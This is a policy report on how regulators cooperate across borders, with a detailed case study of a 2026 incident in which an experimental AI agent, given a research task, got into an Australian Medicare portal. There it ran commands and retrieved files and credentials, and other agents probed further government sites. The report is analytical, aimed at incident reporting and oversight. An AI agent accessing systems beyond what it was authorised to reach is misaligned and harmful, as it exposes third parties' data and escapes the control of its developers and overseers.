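By June 2023 the FTC had responded to 175 requests for files from 43 agencies in 20 countries. It had also issued more than 140 civil investigative demands in 67 investigations for 21 foreign agencies. Most of this activity came after the FTC's first report on the Act in 2009, so use of the Act has grown. Still, the totals average about eleven sharing requests and four assisted investigations a year, while consumers reported more than 1.4 million cross-border frauds to the FTC between January 2015 and June 2023.

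The users are also concentrated in Canada and Britain, whose agencies make up 23 of the 43 that received files and 12 of the 21 that received evidence. They range from national regulators to the Toronto police and a county council in Staffordshire. No African agency appears on either list, and Colombia's is the only one from Latin America. Canadian and British officials have worked with the FTC for decades and know what it can provide, though nothing in the Act favours their countries. The FTC has tried to build such relationships more widely through staff exchanges, and has hosted officials from more than 41 jurisdictions.

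The results of this help are often unknown, because foreign agencies do not always tell the FTC what they did with the evidence and many investigations never become public. The examples above are the successes that the FTC knows about and chose to present to Congress when asking it to keep the law.

#### Could an AI regulator use it?

A foreign regulator would have a good chance of getting help if a developer had lied to customers about a product's safety, because that is deception in any country. It would have a weaker case if the developer had broken a purely technical duty, such as a duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, since the FTC administers no similar rule. The Act also requires the foreign body to have law enforcement or investigative authority. Most regulators do, but an AI safety institute that only tests models with developers' permission would probably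 not qualify.

#### An expiry date

Congress wrote the Act to lapse after seven years and has renewed it twice, in 2012 and 2020. The second renewal, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116–173* (2020), moved the expiry date to 30 September 2027. In 2011 the FTC's commissioners asked Congress to remove the expiry date, and in 2019 they asked it to renew the Act. The agency asked for a permanent law in 2023, when it announced that the cross-border share of fraud complaints had risen from under 1% to over 11% in about thirty years. In January 2026 the FTC (2026) repeated the request under new leadership and warned that a lapse would significantly curtail its work with foreign partners.

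Commissioners appointed by different presidents have supported the Act, which suggests that it is not very controversial, but helping foreign regulators in general is becoming more controversial. Representative Warren Davidson has proposed the HOMEFRONT Act, which his office says would stop American courts and agencies from enforcing foreign penalties for online speech that the US Constitution protects. A foreign agency planning a long investigation can't be sure that the FTC will still have the same powers when the agency needs its help.

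Canada modelled parts of its 2010 anti-spam law on the US SAFE WEB Act, and other countries could do the same. Matthew Boswell, who headed Canada's Competition Bureau, said the Bureau can now use its investigative powers to help a foreign partner even when it has no case of its own.

### Data protection in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives EU countries one set of rules on personal data but leaves enforcement to national authorities. To avoid up to 27 separate investigations of the same company, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base takes the lead, an arrangement known as the "one-stop shop".

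Suppose a woman in Spain complains about an app whose maker has its European headquarters in Dublin. The Spanish authority passes the complaint to the Irish authority, which investigates and drafts a decision. Authorities in the other countries concerned have four weeks to object, for instance because they think the fine is too low. If the Irish authority rejects a serious objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and the Irish authority must follow its ruling in the final decision.

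An authority can also ask another for information or an inspection, and the other must answer within a month. Authorities can run joint operations too, so Spanish officials, for example, could take part in an investigation in Ireland. They could use investigative powers there if Irish law and the Irish authority allowed it.

On paper, the GDPR provides the strongest enforcement cooperation of the systems described here, because a host regulator can contest the home regulator's decision and win. Under the securities memorandum or SAFE WEB, a regulator can ask for evidence but has no say in what the other regulator decides.

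#### Why it has been slow

Data protection authorities enforced the same law, the GDPR, but their national procedural rules and approaches differed. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, these differences made the one-stop shop less effective. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* describes many cases as slow and fragmented, with limited transparency for the people and companies involved. A complaint could meet one country's requirements but not another's, and authorities could disagree about when a company was entitled to respond to the findings.

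The lead authority also has a lot of control over the pace of a case, because other authorities can't object to a draft decision until it writes one. Authorities in countries that host many technology companies lead a large share of the biggest cases, so a backlog in one office delays decisions for people all over Europe.

#### The 2025 reform

On 26 November 2025, EU lawmakers adopted a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border GDPR complaints. Pingen (2026) expects it to improve cooperation between authorities. The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026 but will apply only from 2 April 2027, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

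The agreed text sets the same conditions for complaints in every country and gives both sides the right to be heard and to see provisional findings. Authorities must finish an investigation within 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases, according to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*. Cases that need only simple cooperation must finish within 12 months. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement* describes another of its proposals, a shared electronic file for the authorities. This would let the other authorities see problems before the draft decision arrives, when the lead authority can still easily change its approach.

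Even with these limits, a complex case could take 27 months, and a company can then challenge the decision in court. The Irish Independent found in 2024 that the Irish authority had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed over five years. A long wait may be tolerable in a dispute over how a company stored customer data, but an AI developer could release and retire several models in the same period. An AI regulator would therefore need a quick way to restrict a product while the main case continued. The GDPR lets an authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

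### Privacy cases beyond the EU

The GDPR's procedures oblige only European authorities to cooperate. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. More than two years later, commissioner Guido Scorza told a conference that Clearview had neither paid nor deleted the data, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Scorza blamed the lack of an international convention on enforcing such decisions. The authority had similar trouble with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose developer said that the GDPR did not apply to it. Italy could block the service at home but could do little more.

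Authorities in Canada, Australia and the United States had a better result with Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Hackers broke into the Toronto company's network in July 2015 and exposed the details of about 36 million users. The Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners investigated. The FTC used SAFE WEB to share information with them, and they contributed to the American case.

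Each agency then reached its own settlement with the company under its own law. The agencies had to agree on what had happened, but not on a common penalty or whose rules took priority. In 2017 the three agencies received an international award for the investigation. It helped that the company was based in Canada, whose privacy commissioner wanted to pursue the case. Italy had no such partner in the United States in its case against Clearview.

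AI regulators could work the same way. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in three countries, one agency could obtain the developer's test records, another could collect patients' complaints and a third could rerun the conversations in its own language. Each could then use the combined evidence in its own proceedings. The agencies would need laws that let them exchange confidential material, but they would not have to agree on what makes a chatbot dangerous.

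### Online safety and product recalls

Online safety regulators supervise how social media companies and other platforms deal with harmful content. Many of their laws are only a few years old, and their international body, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, started in November 2022. Its members are the regulators of Australia, Fiji, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea and the UK, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Niamh Hodnett appointed Chair of Global Online Safety Regulators Network* (2025). The network has no member from the United States, where many of the largest platforms are based.

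According to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members set up working groups on supervising platforms and assessing risks, held sessions on subjects such as deepfakes and terrorist content, and brought together 19 young people from nine countries to discuss life online. Members also maintain an index of their countries' rules, which should help regulators find where these rules agree and differ, according to eSafety's *The Global Online Safety Regulators Network*. In January 2026, the members set out a common position on checking users' ages (Ofcom, 2026).

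Some of this work helps prepare for enforcement. A platform will find it harder to argue that an expectation is unreasonable when nine regulators share it. A small regulator such as Fiji's can also learn how a larger one supervises the same company. But the network reported no joint investigations or exchanges of evidence in a case. It has no power over platforms, and membership does not give a regulator the right to another member's files. If Fiji's regulator wanted internal documents that a platform had given to Ofcom, it would have to rely on British law.

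National product safety agencies exchange more specific information through GlobalRecalls, a public OECD website that gathers their recall notices. If one country recalls a baby rattle because small parts come off, an official elsewhere can search for the rattle and check whether local shops sell it. The OECD also brings agencies together for awareness campaigns on particular hazards.

A recall notice has no legal effect outside the country that issued it. A regulator abroad must decide under its own law whether the product is dangerous, and the notice will not contain the laboratory report or injury records behind the first decision. The notice can also arrive late, because agencies usually negotiate with the company before publishing one. These problems would be worse for AI, because developers change their models after release. An AI recall database would have to record the exact version,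 settings and safeguards in use so that officials abroad could tell whether people in their country faced the same fault.

### National authorities under the EU AI Act

All EU member states apply the same AI Act, but in March 2026 they were struggling to coordinate its enforcement, according to *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026). National systems have different structures and approaches, and some authorities are short of capacity, so countries could apply the same rule inconsistently.

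The AI Act allows for much of this variety. The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Each country chooses its authorities. Spain created a new AI agency, while Ireland divided the work among existing regulators. A Spanish official with a question about an Irish company's product may first have to find out which Irish regulator is responsible, and that regulator may know a lot about banks or medical devices but very little about AI.

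Officials told Bertuzzi that the main remedies were a single point of contact in each country and stronger coordination at EU level, but they expected no quick solution. A single point of contact is cheap and worth having because foreign regulators would know whom to call, but the agency that receives a request would still need enough staff to answer it.

IOSCO dealt with this problem by checking what a regulator could do before accepting it as a full signatory. The EU cannot screen its own members this way, because the AI Act applies to all of them whether or not their authorities are ready. It could still copy the practice of publishing what each authority is missing. Before the first large cross-border AI cases arrive, it could also set deadlines for answering requests, instead of waiting more than seven years as it did with the GDPR.

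## How does a government learn of an AI incident that began in another country?

A government usually learns of an AI incident that began abroad from the company responsible, if the company chooses to tell it. Treaties require governments to warn each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but no treaty does this for AI. In 2026, an AI agent from an American company entered a government data portal in Australia, and with no such treaty in place, senior security officials in Canberra heard about it three months later.

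### The Medicare incident

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. In June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental agent that it did not intend to release. It asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then got into the Medicare portal.

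Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) is the source for the report to the Signals Directorate, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) is the source for the first call back to OpenAI.

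| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the agent got in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at about 4 or 5 am. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. | 84 |
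| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute. | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time. | 95 |

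Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

#### What the agent reached

OpenAI said the agent ran commands on the portal, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics (statement quoted at length in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). It said the agent did not reach any individual patient's records. Bot Mutiny points out that nobody outside the company and the government has confirmed this.

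OpenAI's first notice, an email of 10 September, said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but the statement later that month listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. A security team needs to know early whether credentials were taken, because it may have to change passwords and keys. First reports are often wrong, so a reporting system has to require both prompt notice and later updates.

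It is also unclear whether the agent broke in. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived versions of the portal and found that it had allowed guest access since an upgrade in March 2025, so the agent may have used access that the site permitted. But The Record did this analysis before OpenAI disclosed the commands and the credentials. If a law required companies to report only proven hacks, a company could have spent weeks arguing about whether this incident was one.

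OpenAI's agents also reached systems at three other Australian bodies. The company notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It said the activity at the institute fell below its threshold for disclosure because the data seemed to be open to the public. OpenAI has not fully explained the threshold, so an affected agency cannot tell what else might fall below it.

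#### Whose delay was it?

For the first 54 of the 92 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out because another of its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which led the company to search its records of earlier training and testing.

For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but did not tell Australia. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company said it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. During this period, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who said Altman did not mention the incident. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that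 the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The last nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, a weekend fell in between, and staff wanted to confirm the vulnerability before raising the alarm. No one in the chain was obviously careless, but they treated the email as a routine report of a software flaw, when the more important news was that an American company had lost control of an AI agent.

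A faster government response would therefore have saved at most nine days, and prompt notification by OpenAI at most 29. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

#### Did anyone else warn Australia?

The only warning described in news reports came from OpenAI, not from an American agency. It is not publicly known whether any US official knew about the incident before September. There is also no sign that a warning came through the testing network. Australia's institute belongs to the network but was among the last to hear about the incident.

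OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and may be the only body with the full list. A government that wants to know whether its neighbours were also affected would have to ask each of them, or ask OpenAI. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but did not name them.

### What the Australian review recommended

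The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed the case with several security agencies. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on who should report what, to whom and at what threshold. The terms also linked the review to Australia's work on common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked for malicious cyber attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early. The review therefore called for faster information sharing between technical agencies, the agencies that support them and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

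Three of the 18 recommendations bear most directly on reporting from abroad:

- Recommendation 1 is to exchange more information with leading developers, including through international initiatives, expert forums and staff exchanges.
- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It covers misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a system's developer or user did not intend, as well as cyber incidents.
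- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage timely reports, including of near misses. One option is to protect those who report, along the lines of Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident.

The government accepted all 18, but they do not yet require any company to report anything. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the planned safeguards will include breach reporting, alongside a new regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a mandatory regime.

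Recommendation 3 fills a gap in Australia's disclosure rules. New laws there already require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But an organisation can only disclose an intrusion it has noticed, and in this case the bot's owner knew about it first.

The review covers international matters in less detail. It supports international cooperation to strengthen standards and oversight, but Recommendation 1 is about contact with companies, not a promise from the US government to pass on what American agencies learn. Australia cannot legislate for such a promise.

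### Which laws already require a report?

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, those classed as posing "systemic risk" under the AI Act. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are being phased in. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

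| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Can the recipient tell a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | It may, if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement |
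| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | The same kinds of harm, without the code's addition | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority of the EU country where the incident happened | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | The law lists state bodies and the federal government, but no foreign ones |
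| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | It has no duty to |

#### Would these laws have helped Australia?

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California was the closest thing it had to a home regulator with a reporting law, SB 53. The Medicare incident in Australia probably did not trigger that law, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe, and OpenAI did not say the agent had deceived the company itself. If OpenAI had filed a report anyway, California's Office of Emergency Services could have passed it to the US federal government, but SB 53 has no provision for passing it to the Australian government.

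The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. If that deadline had applied, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. It is doubtful that the deadline applied, because the agent was internal, nobody in Europe could use it, and the affected system was in Australia. The report would also have gone to the EU in Brussels rather than to the Australian government.

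Under the EU's rule for high-risk uses, the developer reports an incident to the country where the harm occurred. This feature is worth copying because that country's regulator learns of the incident directly and does not have to rely on another country's regulator to pass on the news. No such rule exists outside the EU.

All these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so a company that does not look at its records can stay within the law for a long time. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, an indication of how much a developer can miss. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally. Those summaries might show that a developer's monitoring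 is weak, but they would not reveal an intrusion into a statistics portal.

### How countries warn each other about nuclear accidents

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear power station in Sweden. Within five months, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

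The country where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. This duty applies when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in a way that could matter for another country's radiation safety. The country first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, and later adds the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and the protective measures taken. Each country names a contact point available at all hours. A government can mark information as confidential.

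The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which dates from 1990, is a separate tool for explaining how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7. Officials rate an event by its harm to people and the environment and by how far the safeguards failed. The loss of most of a plant's safety systems can therefore be rated level 3 even if no radiation escapes. The same approach would suit AI incidents such as the Medicare one, which did little harm but exposed a serious failure of control.

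Countries have not always used the convention. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. French and German authorities traced it to the southern Urals, and in 2019 a large international group of scientists concluded that it probably came from Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country has ever reported an accident. Because the amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify even if the release was its own. The convention gives the IAEA no power to investigate and sets no penalty.

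### How countries warn each other about disease

The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, bind 196 countries. Each has a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. When health officials find an unusual outbreak, they ask four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
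- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Countries must report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox. A country that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, must also, as far as it can, tell WHO within 24 hours. AI regulators have no duty of this kind.

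WHO can act on news reports or tips from doctors without waiting for an official notification. It can ask the government concerned to confirm them and expect a first reply within 24 hours. WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak without a formal notification. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a statement about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January but did not receive it until 3 January. The delay mattered because officials elsewhere were deciding that week whether to screen travellers.

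In both systems, the government that must raise the alarm often has reasons not to. The systems have worked best when someone else could detect the problem, as the Swedish power station did in 1986. AI incidents leave less evidence for outsiders. The traces are in the developer's records and the victim's server logs, where an agent's requests can look like ordinary traffic. Outsiders can still detect some incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that groups of agents, which it linked to OpenAI, had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June.

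### What would a cross-border AI alert need?

#### Shared severity classes

Regulators need to agree on which incidents deserve an alert. If every government had received each of OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, officials would soon have stopped reading them. But the Medicare incident would have stayed private if alerts covered only catastrophes, as they mostly do in California.

WHO's questions adapt fairly well to AI incidents. An AI version could ask whether the harm is serious, whether the system did something its developer did not expect, whether the incident reached another country, and whether the same system could do it again elsewhere. For the Medicare incident, the answer is yes to all but the first, so it would pass a test that required two yes answers out of four. The questions could also be answered early, because none of them requires a finished investigation.

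A scale could then set the speed and reach of the alert:

| Class | Example | First alert | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An agent probes a foreign website and fails to get in. | In a monthly summary | The home country's contact point |
| Significant | An agent gains non-public access to a foreign system without serious harm. | Within 72 hours | Contact points in the home country and the affected country |
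| Serious | An agent disrupts a foreign hospital, or its developer cannot stop it. | Within 24 hours | Contact points in all participating countries |

The Medicare incident is significant on this scale. An alert would have been due by 15 August, so if Australia had a staffed contact point, its security officials could have learned of the incident after 57 days instead of 92. The monthly summaries might also have helped, since several failed attempts in different countries can reveal a pattern that no single agency would notice.

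In 2024 the OECD published definitions of AI incidents and hazards, and in 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Regulators in Kenya and Canada, for example, could already use these to file comparable reports. The framework does not specify how quickly to report or to whom, and the Paris Call of November 2026 commits its signers only to explore whether an alert mechanism would help.

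#### A contact point in each country

OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox because it was an obvious address for reporting a software flaw. A national contact point would be an office with a published address, staff on duty at all hours, and the authority to wake people up. Most countries would not need to create one, since many already have a national cyber emergency team. That team would need instructions on when to bring in the AI institute, the safety regulator and ministers, the step at which Australia lost time.

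The nuclear and health systems rely on governments to report incidents because power stations and hospitals already report to national authorities. With AI, the developer usually knows first, and its home government may not know at all. It would be safer to require the developer to alert the home and host countries' contact points at the same time. If the developer forgets one, the other can pass on the alert, and neither government can withhold the information on its own.

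Suppose an American company finds that its agent has entered the records system of a hospital in Nairobi. The company sends a short alert to the contact points in the United States and Kenya. Kenya's team calls the hospital, which changes its passwords and saves its server logs before they are overwritten. The American team asks the company to keep the agent's records and checks whether other countries were affected. A week later the company corrects its first account. Both regulators now have evidence to work with, even if neither opens a case.

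Contact points should also accept tips from outsiders, as WHO does, because a research lab like Transluce, an employee or a hospital technician may notice a problem before the developer does.

#### Protection for confidential details

A company will report less if it expects the report to be used to prosecute it. Australia's limited-use idea is a reasonable answer, provided it protects the report without excusing the conduct. A regulator could not use the report itself to fine the company, but it could open an investigation and formally demand documents that establish the same facts. A host regulator may have to send that demand through the developer's home country, so it also needs the report to ensure that the evidence is preserved in the meantime.

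Reports of near misses deserve stronger protection than reports of actual breaches, because near misses are unlikely to come to light any other way. Recommendation 4 of the Australian review rightly includes them.

### Would alerts expose vulnerabilities?

A detailed report of an AI incident can show readers how to repeat it. OpenAI explained in an email to Services Australia that the server would carry out instructions sent through a public page, without a password. If the company had sent the same text to a hundred governments on the first day, one leak would have put the portal at risk before anyone repaired it. Some recipients might also have been tempted to use the information themselves.

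Software companies already have a routine for reporting flaws. The finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details. An AI alert could follow the same steps. The first message to other countries would contain only the date, the class of incident, the kind of system affected and whether the danger continues. The technical details would go first to the owner of the affected system and its country's contact point, and to others after the repair. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, so the wait need not be long in a case like this one.

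The objection is harder to answer when the weakness is in the model rather than the victim's server. If someone finds a reliable way to make a widely used model ignore its safeguards, every host regulator has a reason to know, and a repair may take months. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded may never be repaired. Governments could tell each other that the method exists but share the method itself only with one or two trusted institutes, which would confirm that it works. Other regulators would then have to take the finding on trust.

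Reporting an incident may also hurt the country or company that reports it. In November 2021 South Africa quickly told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later called Omicron, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing them for good science. A developer that reports every incident will likewise look more dangerous than a rival that reports none. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by fining companies that report late or not at all, and by asking those with no incidents to explain how they looked for them.

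## What legal barriers stop one regulator from acting for another?

A regulator that pursues a company based abroad can face a different legal barrier at each stage of the case, from delivering the first notice to collecting the fine. Most of these barriers have known workarounds, but the workarounds are usually much more effective against a company that has offices and money in the regulator's country.

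| Stage | Barrier | A known way round |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a notice | A foreign court may not accept a notice sent by email. | Require the company to appoint a local representative. |
| Getting evidence | A regulator cannot compel anyone on foreign territory. | Ask the home regulator or a court there. |
| Sharing evidence | Secrecy and privacy laws restrict what agencies may send. | Agree conditions before the transfer. |
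| Comparing the laws | The conduct may be legal in the country asked to help. | Agree on common offences, or drop the condition. |
| Enforcing an order | Courts avoid deciding what people in other countries may see. | Limit the order to local users. |
| Collecting a fine | Courts do not collect another government's penalties. | Claim money for victims, or seize local assets. |
| Facing the home constitution | American courts do not enforce orders that violate free speech rights. | Restrict the service at home. |

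### Serving a notice and proving jurisdiction

A regulator's case usually starts with a formal notice that demands information or warns of a penalty. Delivering that notice abroad can count as using state power on another country's territory. For lawsuits, many countries avoid this problem through the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which an authority in the recipient's country delivers the papers. The convention covers only civil and commercial matters, and countries disagree on whether these include a regulator's notices.

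Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, emails its notices to American companies, which British law allows. The American message board 4chan argued that the notices had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had bypassed the legal assistance treaty between the two countries, according to *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, a note by the law firm Katten. An American judge dismissed 4chan's lawsuit in 2026 without ruling on this argument.

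Legislators can avoid disputes over serving notices abroad by requiring foreign companies to name a local representative who can accept them. The EU's AI Act requires this of most non-EU developers of general-purpose models. A company can still refuse to name a representative, but the refusal is easy to prove.

The regulator must also show that its law covers the company. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, copies photographs of faces from the public internet into a database that its customers search. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million for including UK residents in the database. In 2023 a tribunal held that Clearview's work fell outside UK data protection law because its customers were foreign police forces and government agencies.

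The Upper Tribunal, a higher court, reversed that decision in October 2025. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) reports that the ICO won on three of its four grounds, and that serving foreign agencies did not exempt Clearview. The judges also held that the law can cover a company because its work relates to monitoring by somebody else, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* explains. A statute with similar wording could likewise cover an AI developer whose customers used a model in ways that affected people in the UK.

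The ICO had won only the right to bring the case. The Upper Tribunal sent it back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). On 19 December 2025, Clearview got permission to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, the ICO noted in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). By then the parties had spent more than three and a half years on the preliminary question of jurisdiction.

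A clearer test in the statute can shorten this stage. The Online Safety Act, for example, covers a foreign service that has a significant number of British users or targets the British market. 4chan had told advertisers that over 7% of its 20 million monthly visitors were British, according to court extracts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), so Ofcom could rely on that statement.

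### Getting evidence

A regulator that cannot compel anyone abroad can still put pressure on a company's local business, which large companies usually have. In 2026 Meta, X and TikTok went to court over Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content. They lost because they had not shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A company with no British staff or assets can decline to answer, as 4chan did.

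The main formal channel between governments is the mutual legal assistance treaty. A ministry in one country asks a ministry in the other to obtain evidence through its own courts and police. Governments wrote these treaties mostly for criminal cases, and only some allow help with administrative ones. The process is also slow, and a panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Since 2022 British and American investigators have been able to send orders directly to communications companies in the other country, but only for serious crime. A regulator investigating a missing risk assessment would get little help from either route.

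Foreign tribunals, and the parties to their cases, can also ask a US court to order someone to produce evidence. In 2004, in a dispute between the chip makers Intel and AMD, the Supreme Court held that this could include evidence for a European Commission investigation. It also held that judges may refuse such requests, and the lower court then refused AMD's. To qualify, an AI regulator would have to show that its procedure was enough like a tribunal's.

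#### Blocking statutes

Some countries forbid companies from cooperating with foreign investigators except through official channels. France prohibits people from handing over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. In 2007 its highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information from a former company director for a lawsuit by California's insurance commissioner. Chinese law requires government approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, so the developer of DeepSeek could not freely answer a foreign investigator.

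A blocking statute may not excuse a company from obeying a foreign order. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts may order French companies to produce documents despite the French statute, which can force a company to break one country's law or the other's. A regulator can prevent this conflict by sending its request through the official channel. French companies can also ask a government office whether the statute applies, and since 2022 the office has had to reply within a month.

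#### Proving intent when an AI agent acted alone

Even with all the documents, investigators of an AI incident may be unable to prove a crime. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore examined how Australian law applies when an AI model breaks into a computer system without human involvement. For the main hacking offences, prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access or the change to the data. If an AI agent acted outside its instructions, there may be no such person. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the model was given its task in the mistaken belief that it had no internet access.

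A country that cannot point to a suspected crime may be unable to use a legal assistance treaty to get help from abroad, yet it may need the developer's records to find out whether a crime took place. Victims who sue have a similar problem. Sparke Helmore notes that an individual could be unable to obtain evidence of what the AI company did, or of recklessness.

Legislators could require developers to take reasonable steps to control their agents. A regulator would then have to prove that the precautions were inadequate, which is easier than proving what anyone intended. The regulator would still need the developer's records, but it could ask for them without first alleging a crime.

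### Sharing evidence

Even if the home regulator already has the documents, its officials may break the law by passing them on. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. These duties of confidentiality also help regulators, because companies are more open with an agency they trust to keep secrets.

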